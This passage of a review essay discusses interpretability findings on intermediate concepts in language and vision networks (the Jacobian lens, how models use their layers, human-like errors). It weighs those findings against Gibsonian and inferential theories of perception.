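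The researchers gave a model a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, and swapping its direction for that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top reading in Opus 4.5 was 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

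*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, by an outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to assess the work, considers a rival explanation for models' apparent use of intermediate steps. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might add a general "Frenchness" to a request for a capital and get Paris without ever representing France as a country. If so, swapping France for another country should work at about the same depth as swapping Paris for another capital. In Anthropic's experiments, swapping the intermediate fact took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. The reviewer finds this convincing, but notes that the two swaps were about equally effective for some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The reviewer also expects the lens to miss some concepts and report some that are absent, and so recommends it more for finding hypotheses than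 for confirming them.

Other researchers have since analysed and modified the lens. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat its readings as an expectation over what the model will say later, and break this down into predictions that reach only a short way ahead and involve few concepts. *U-Space* (2026) describes a variant called the R-Lens, which limits the errors that build up in calculating J and gives cleaner readings of earlier layers. *The Residual Stream*, the blog of the model-exploration site Neuronpedia, lists a further version, the J++ Lens, from October 2026.

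In tests of line-length perception, the Jacobian lens showed no numbers when a model only had to continue a wrapped passage. When the model had to state a line's length, numbers appeared, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give the first letter of the number, the same swap changed "F" to "S". The swap had no effect on where the model broke lines.

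Gurnee and colleagues had already shown that an earlier Claude model uses a count to break lines, but a researcher with only this lens might conclude that no count is involved. The count that controls line breaks and the one the model can report therefore seem to be at least partly separate states, and only the reportable one is available for new questions. Similarly, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed a model's answer about which language a passage was in, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

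### Successive stages or a refined guess

The Dallas circuit and the sum suggest that layers work in sequence, each building on the last. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested how far this holds by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, but removing the first layer was catastrophic.

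They propose four stages. Early layers join tokens into words and names, the next layers build features from the context, later ones turn these features into candidate next tokens, and the last ones sharpen the choice by suppressing unsuitable candidates. They warn that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap. They call these "stages of inference" only in the machine-learning sense, so a stage need not involve drawing a conclusion from premises.

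The robustness of language models to swapping or removing middle layers limits how long the chain of steps can be. If each middle layer depended on the result of the one before it, swapping two neighbouring layers should do serious damage. But each layer adds its output to a running state, so a few steps spread over many layers could survive the loss of any one layer.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) argue that the second half of a model mostly adjusts a prediction. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half affected the current prediction but hardly changed what later layers added or what the model predicted for later tokens. Using the logit lens, they saw the final answer form over the same layers. The model did not use more depth for questions with more steps or for harder mathematics problems. When they mapped a small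 model's layers onto those of a larger one, layers at the same relative depth matched best, as though the larger model did the same work in smaller steps.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern, in which early layers favour common words and later layers replace them with words that suit the context. According to *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), models trained for reasoning do not use a significantly greater share of their depth than the models they came from.

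This is hard to reconcile with the sum, in which 21 and 42 separated at about 70% of the model's depth. The studies used different models, however, and averaging over many questions can miss an ordered calculation in one of them. Csordás and colleagues also tested whether longer questions need more layers. A model that worked out several facts in parallel, like the shortcut for tracking a light switch, would need few or no extra layers. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against a chain of steps that gets longer as the question does than against intermediate variables. Training also matters, because small models they trained from scratch on mathematics did use later layers for later steps.

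### What carries over to vision

The test with several questions also applies directly to vision networks, for instance to a network's represented distance and its answers about size, reach and time to contact. Vision networks probably have parallel routes too, since a direct link like the one from Dallas to Austin doesn't depend on language. A network could get an object's distance both through a shortcut from its outline and through a slower route that uses the layout of the ground. Intervening on one route would then have only part of the expected effect.

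Language models train on text that often states the intermediate facts, so a model that learns to predict "Texas" after "Dallas is a city in" can reuse what it learned when the question is about the capital of the state Dallas is in. A network trained only to label photographs never has to output the camera's tilt. VGGT is closer to a language model in this respect because it has to output camera positions and depth together.

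The lenses transfer less well because they depend on a vocabulary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the directions the Jacobian lens finds in language models approximately match those in vision models after a rotation, and that the match extends to video models. This is evidence that the networks arrange concepts in similar ways, but not that they reach those concepts by similar steps. The lens also reveals least in the early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues place the model's equivalent of perception.

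The two kinds of network should be easiest to compare on ambiguous input. In the Anthropic study, researchers gave a model a blend of the input codes for two countries. In the early layers, the model's state varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the model's depth onwards, the state stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly as the proportions changed. People likewise see a shaded disc as either a bump or a hollow, with nothing in between. But a row of simple thresholds would also produce the switch, so researchers would still have to show that the choice depends on a represented prior. One way would be to change which country the earlier text makes more likely and find the state that represents this expectation.

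## What the findings mean for theories of perception

Both sides in the dispute over perception can appeal to trained networks. The argument for direct perception has three premises:

1. Neural networks perceive successfully from their input alone.
2. They contain no inference stage.
3. Animal brains perceive in the same way.

If all of these are true, animals perceive without inference. But that conclusion requires the networks that succeed to be the same ones that lack an inference stage. The network that detects collisions by adding up motion signals has no inference stage, but it does only one narrow job. VGGT can reconstruct a whole scene from a few photographs, but its camera estimates depend on an earlier step that matches points between the photographs.

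### Direct fit

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein's *Direct-fit to nature* (2020) turned this line of thought into a theory of the brain. They use "direct fit", with "direct" taken from Gibson, to mean learning that adjusts a very large number of weights over a very large number of examples until a network does its task well, without an explicit model of how the examples arise. They think brains learn in the same way, and they compare this to evolution, which fits species to their surroundings without understanding them.

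To show what such learning can and cannot do, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to predict the height of a sine wave at positions between −5 and 5. When tested from −15 to 15, the network was accurate at new positions within the training range but failed outside it. A formula with one adjustable number would have been right at every position. They then trained the same network on an irregular curve made by a random process, using positions across the whole range. It predicted new points on this curve well, although no simple formula describes it.

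Hasson and colleagues think the visual world is more like the irregular curve. A network whose examples cover nearly everything it will encounter only has to interpolate, judging each new case by similar ones. FaceNet, a face-recognition network, learned from 200 million photographs of 8 million people and could then tell apart people who were not in them. Hasson and colleagues expect that if the photographs had shown only Western faces, it would have done badly on East Asian ones, much as people do with kinds of faces they have rarely seen.

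Gibson's critics complained that direct perception was too vague to test without a working model. Hasson and colleagues believe that neural networks now provide one, because they learn to turn input into useful action without reconstructing the world or learning explicit rules about it.

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) distinguishes models, which express theories of how something works, from tools, which scientists use to find things out. As tools, networks can reveal how much information images contain. For example, networks trained without labels or prior knowledge of lighting or materials learned to distinguish degrees of gloss. In a footnote, Wichmann and Geirhos speculate that Gibson would have appreciated such demonstrations, since networks have extracted much more from images and videos than some vision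 scientists had thought possible. But they judge networks "promising" and "not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise objects.

### What training adds to the input

A trained network receives only the image when it gives its answer, but the answer also depends on its weights, and training can put facts into them that the image does not contain. Suppose a network has learned to judge distance from a camera 1.6 m above the road, and someone lowers the camera to 0.8 m. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 14 m away now touches the road 40 pixels below the horizon instead of 80, and the network's old conversion gives 700 × 1.6/40 = 28 m. The image still specifies the distance in camera heights (17.5), but the conversion to metres came from training.

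A Gibsonian could reply that an animal doesn't need metres, because it can use its own eye height as the unit. This is a good reply for distance, but it doesn't explain why the motion networks of Rideaux and Welchman estimated faint patterns to be slower or faster depending on the images they had trained on.

In *Perceptual Learning: Differentiation or Enrichment?* (1955), James and Eleanor Gibson contrasted two accounts of perceptual learning. According to the enrichment account, experience adds something, such as a memory or an inference, to a poor sensation. According to the differentiation account, which they favoured, the perceiver comes to respond to differences that were always in the input. In their experiment, people got better with practice at picking out copies of one scribble from a pack of similar scribbles.

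Some training resembles differentiation. The stereo network of Goncalves and Welchman began with identical patterns for the two eyes and came to respond to mismatches that had always been in the images. The motion network is harder to classify. Both versions could detect low contrast, but they associated it with different speeds. Learning how contrast relates to speed is learning something about the world, which is closer to enrichment. However, the networks didn't represent this relation as a premise, so enrichment need not involve inference.

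Networks therefore succeed from their input alone only if we don't count what training has built into their weights. Their success also depends on how much the test differs from the training examples. Hasson and colleagues concede that networks fail badly compared with people when a task requires generalising to a very different context.

### Learning directly and computing in stages

"Direct fit" describes how a network learns but leaves open how the trained network computes its answers. The same kind of training produced shallow networks that add up tuned responses and deeper ones that work in stages. For example, Lepori and colleagues studied a vision transformer that learned to classify each pair of objects before comparing the two pairs.

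Hasson and colleagues anticipate such findings. They call networks "weakly representational" and warn against reading too much into a variable that a researcher recognises inside one. They say that something like a sine function may be detectable in their first network, but only because they put a sine wave into the training data. They regard it as a by-product of fitting and say the network does not use such a rule to extrapolate.

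This is a reasonable warning about probes, which can recover beliefs even from untrained networks. But knowing where a variable came from doesn't tell us whether the network uses it. Lepori and colleagues tested this directly by altering one of the network's intermediate judgements, and its answer changed as expected. In an easier task, their interventions also worked with colours the network had not seen, so the stored variables helped it generalise slightly beyond its training examples.

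The premise that networks contain no inference stage is therefore false in general. It is true of the collision, stereo and motion networks, partly because their designers gave them a single trained layer. For others, such as the network that Xu and colleagues trained to interpret motion during eye movements, nobody has yet done the experiment that would settle the question.

### Speed, feedback and hidden objects

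The remaining premise is that brains work the same way as these networks. Peters and colleagues collected the evidence from humans and monkeys and asked how supporters of the discriminative and generative views would each explain it.

People can understand pictures shown for 50 milliseconds or less, and in some studies for as little as 13. They can sort pictures into categories within 150 to 200 milliseconds, which leaves little time for signals to travel back and forth between areas of the brain. Showing a second pattern straight after the picture seems to block signals returning from higher areas to lower ones, yet people still recognise the picture far more often than chance. These findings are the best evidence that much of recognition takes one forward pass. But the experiments used clear, high-contrast pictures, which provide such strong evidence that a system with a generative model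 would also have little use for its prior.

The visual cortex also has many feedback connections. About two thirds of the possible pairs of visual areas are connected, usually in both directions. The visual system fills in hidden parts of objects, a process called amodal completion. If a post hides the middle of a bar, some cells in the monkey's primary visual cortex respond as though the hidden edge were there, but slightly later than they respond to a visible edge.

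| Finding | Explanation without a generative model | Explanation with a generative model |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise briefly shown pictures | One forward pass is enough | Clear evidence outweighs the prior |
| Difficult pictures take longer | Signals take time to build up, or loops refine the answer | The brain takes more steps to find a good explanation |
| Higher areas send signals back to lower ones | The signals guide learning or attention | The signals carry expectations |
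| Cells respond to hidden edges | Connections between edge detectors fill gaps | Cells represent beliefs about the hidden object |
| People can imagine scenes | Another system borrows the visual areas | One model serves both seeing and imagining |

Amodal completion seems to be the strongest evidence for Helmholtz because it goes beyond what the light contains, but it is often unaffected by what the person knows. People see a simple or symmetrical shape continue behind an obstacle even when they remember that the real object looks different. This could result from a rule built into the connections between neighbouring cells, or from a generative model that has no access to the person's other knowledge. VGGT's ability to match hidden patches is ambiguous because either mechanism could produce it too.

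Peters and colleagues conclude that a single feature, such as feedback, cannot show what kind of system it belongs to. Discriminative networks with loops, for example, are among the best at predicting how accurately and quickly monkeys and people recognise difficult images. Experiments that compare complete models on the same task are more informative. In one, people judged the shape of an object completely covered by cloth. A hybrid model, which combined learned features with a simulation of how objects and cloth produce images, matched people's judgements better than a purely discriminative or purely generative model.

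That experiment is evidence against the premise that brains work like one-pass networks, at least for unusual scenes. The premise is better supported for motion detection in flies. Lappalainen and colleagues gave their network the fly's own wiring, and its cells developed much of the tuning that researchers had recorded in real flies.

### Human-like mistakes

A perceiver's mistakes can reveal how it works, so researchers have also asked whether networks and people get the same images wrong. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested this with models that generate images from text. To classify an image, they added random noise to it and had a model called Imagen remove the noise, guided by the text "A bad photo of a dog". They repeated this for every other category and chose the one whose reconstruction was closest to the original.

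This resembles Helmholtz's idea more closely than anything the networks in the previous sections do, because each category is a hypothesis about what produced the picture, and the answer is the hypothesis that best accounts for the picture. The researchers gave all the categories the same prior probability. They also supplied the procedure for comparing hypotheses, so the experiment doesn't show that training produces it.

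One study compared models and people on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog filled with a pattern of clocks. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% matched the shape for people, 99% for Imagen, and 21% for an ordinary image classifier.

They also measured error consistency, which is how much more often than chance two observers are both right or both wrong on the same images. If each is right on 80% of images, chance alone makes them both right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If they actually match on 80%, their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Imagen's error consistency with people was 0.31, the highest of any model they tested but well below that between two people.

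Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation for Imagen's result, which had seemed to favour perception by generative model. Imagen first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank the test pictures in the same way for a version of CLIP, a discriminative model, its error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.35. With a suitable blur it reached 0.37, well above Imagen's 0.31, and blurring also made it rely more on shape. The human eye and visual system also lose fine detail, especially when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second, as it did in these tests. Most of Imagen's resemblance to people therefore came from the information it received rather than from how it processed that information.

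Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, isolated the effect of the training objective by keeping the architecture, size and data the same. Their networks give each image a score for every category. The relative sizes of the scores determine the category, as in an ordinary classifier, and the sum of their exponentials determines the probability the network assigns to the image itself. If one image scores 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and another scores 5 and 4, the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.73 in both cases, but assigns the second image about 20 times the probability of the first.

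Eleven networks were trained, ranging from one trained only to choose the right category to one trained only to model images. Networks trained on a mixture of the two goals matched people best on all six comparisons, including judgements of gloss, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures and reliance on shape. This is good evidence that learning the structure of images makes a network more human-like. It isn't evidence for an inference stage, because each of these networks can classify an image in a single pass, and a network can learn the structure of images without using a generative model to interpret them.

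Comparing explanations of an image also does not guarantee a sensible answer. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examined classifiers that work on the same principle as Imagen's. They matched attributes to the right objects better than a CLIP model did, but they relied more on the background and on shortcuts involving the relative size of objects.

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, objects to scoring networks by how well they predict human behaviour or brain activity. It argues that good prediction doesn't show a shared mechanism, since a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but works differently. Popular benchmarks also average over pictures that differ in many ways, so a high score doesn't show which properties of the pictures mattered. The paper recommends testing whether networks reproduce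 the results of controlled experiments, in which researchers change one property at a time, and argues that object-recognition networks account for almost none of these results.

The criticism is convincing for object classifiers, as Imagen's score illustrates. It is less convincing for networks trained on a single perceptual judgement. The pitch networks of Saddler and colleagues reproduced the main human results in five controlled listening experiments, and Rideaux and Welchman used their motion network to predict how people would judge a new kind of moving pattern.

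Networks with very different designs often match brain recordings about equally well. Some researchers take this as a sign that all capable systems are approaching a single best representation of the world. Bosch and colleagues think that systems resemble one another where they face the same constraints, so the resemblance should vary from case to case. They also think the differences can be just as useful as the similarities. Bees, for example, cannot see red, but they can see ultraviolet, which lets them find markings on flowers that people cannot see. Their vision is adapted to different needs, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an imperfect version of human vision.

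If they are right, nobody can establish in general that brains work like networks. A network with the same wiring and task as a fly's motion-detecting circuit is a reasonable guide to that circuit, but a network that only sorts photographs into categories is a much poorer guide to human vision, which serves many other purposes.

### From intermediate variables to inference

The opposite argument also starts from neural networks. Networks that learn perceptual tasks come to represent intermediate facts they were not trained to output. Working out an answer from represented facts is inference. Brains learn under similar pressures, so they probably infer as well.

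The networks support the first step, but not consistently. The relations between pairs of objects and the matches between photographs passed tests in which researchers changed or disabled part of the network. However, Lepori and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch did not always develop stages when stages would have helped. Many other claims about intermediate facts rest on probes alone.

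Whether the facts a network represents are evidence of inference depends on what those facts are about. Gibson accepted that perceivers can detect complicated relations in the light, especially relations that appear as the observer moves. A match between the same point in two views is one such relation, so a network that finds matches and then uses them to work out a scene's shape could be picking up an invariant in several steps. Gibson rejected the idea that perceivers must supplement the light with memories and assumptions, and matching requires neither.

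Comparing two pairs of objects is closer to inference, because the network combines two judgements about objects into a third, but everything it needs is still visible in the picture. To support Helmholtz's full theory, researchers would have to find a network that represents an assumption about the world separately from the evidence and combines the two to interpret an ambiguous image. None of the vision networks described so far has been shown to do this. The closest candidate, the motion network's preference for slow speeds, turned out to be a set of constants.

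The argument that brains learn under similar pressures supports inference no better than it supported direct perception. Fast recognition of clear pictures suggests that brains often don't need a chain of steps, and the findings about feedback and hidden edges fit both theories. The results with draped objects give inference more support, because the model that best matched people included a simulation of how scenes produce images.

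### Perception by an acting animal

Ecological psychologists, who continue Gibson's work, could reject both arguments on the grounds that a passive classifier is the wrong test. Gibson held that animals perceive in order to act and act in order to perceive. A person who cannot tell whether a disc is a bump or a hollow can tilt it towards the light or touch it. A classifier receives one image and a label and cannot seek more information. Hasson and colleagues partly agree. They point out that a network learning a thousand labels has very simple possibilities for action compared with an animal among real objects, and they suggest giving networks bodies that can explore.

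The objection is valid for object classifiers, and it limits what the shaded disc and other single-image examples can show. But letting a network act does not settle whether it uses inference. The networks of Schwarcz and colleagues learned from reward when to act, and their activity still tracked how reliable the signals were. Their actions could end the trial but did not otherwise affect which signal came next. A better experiment would train a network to control a moving camera and then test whether being able to move makes it rely less on represented assumptions. Gibson's theory suggests that it should, because movement supplies the missing information.

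Brette's blog post *Is perception about inference?* describes one problem for Gibson's theory and another for the view that perceiving is inferring. The problem for Gibson is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a wire cube that people can see in two orientations, although nothing in the drawing specifies which is right. The problem for the inference view is that people looking at the front of an apple can easily infer what the back looks like, but they do not see it.

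Brette suggests that a perceiver forms a hypothesis about how its own actions will change the sensory signals and then tests it, and that only the testing produces conscious perception. This would explain why people do not see the back of an apple, which they have not tested. Cells could also respond to a hidden edge without the person seeing it. The proposal keeps inference, but the hypotheses concern the results of looking and moving, which is close to Gibson's view of what perception is for.

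Ecological psychologists also object to the word "representation". On their view, asking which facts a network represents already assumes that perception works by processing internal stand-ins for the world. Faries and Raja, in *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, trace the difficulty of understanding networks to this assumption. Researchers ask which group of units does which step and what each one represents, find no answer, and call the network a black box. Faries and Raja think the questions are at fault and propose using Gibson's notion of information instead. Mangalam makes a related complaint about theories of movement. Scientists use "internal model" as a metaphor, as a claim about brain circuits and as mathematics, and they can escape criticism of one use by switching to another.

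Interventions partly answer both. Researchers can now identify which layers of some networks compare which objects, and predict how altering a particular state will change the answer. These are claims about mechanism, and tests can show them to be false. When Stary and colleagues looked for a stored camera position in one plausible place, they found no sign that the network relied on it. Asking whether a system represents something therefore does not assume that it does, just as looking for a length inside Runeson's planimeter does not assume that it measures length.

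Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) deny in *Rejecting Cognitivism* that networks have representations of their own. An engineer can use the activations of one layer for a new task, but they argue that this makes the activations a representation only for the engineer. They have in mind a strict notion of representation, in which a symbol stands for a thing in the world, as the marks in a computer program do. Trained networks don't have to contain such symbols. But when a later layer depends on a state because of the information it carries, that state is a representation for the network too.

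Hatfield proposed a compromise in *Gibsonian representations and connectionist symbol-processing* (1990). He suggested that a state can represent something by standing for it in the workings of a system, without being a symbol in an internal language. Connectionist networks, the forerunners of today's neural networks, were an example of how a system could have rules and representations of this weaker kind. Hatfield thought direct theorists had rejected representations because they associated them with symbols and chains of reasoning. They could therefore accept an account of the internal processing by which perceivers pick up information.

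Later work on networks fits this proposal well. The units that Zhou and colleagues trained represent motion spreading outwards from a point, and this description specifies the mechanism of pickup without adding an inference. But if Gibson's followers accept such descriptions, they also have to accept evidence that some systems pick up information in stages.

### Which theories the findings constrain

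The classic theories pair rich input with a direct mechanism, or ambiguous input with an inferential one. Neural networks can combine them differently. VGGT can receive enough views to determine a scene up to its overall scale, yet it still uses matching as an intermediate step. Given a faint, uncertain pattern, the motion network produces a definite answer using constants that represent nothing in particular.

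Trained networks now offer a working alternative to inference for some perceptual judgements, which weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that inference was the only candidate for getting from light to the surroundings. The findings also weaken the assumption that seeing depth requires matching features between the eyes. But they undermine the opposing assumption that a system which learns from rich input, with no built-in rules, will do without intermediate facts.

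The findings also favour Orlandi's view of priors over Rescorla's, but this rests on the one illusion that researchers have traced through a network in detail. Rescorla's evidence that people's assumptions about light can change with experience still needs an explanation. A network that could quickly relearn the direction of the light without losing its other abilities would be a better test of the two views.

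The findings do not affect Gibson's account of the light itself. The ratio tau, for example, specifies the time to contact whether or not any animal or network uses it. The findings also have little bearing on the stricter senses of inference. Ludwig and Munroe require a person who takes the premises to support the conclusion, and no measurement of a network's layers could show that there is such a person. Kiefer's argument concerns networks that settle gradually into a consistent set of hypotheses, so the success of one-pass networks neither supports nor weakens it.
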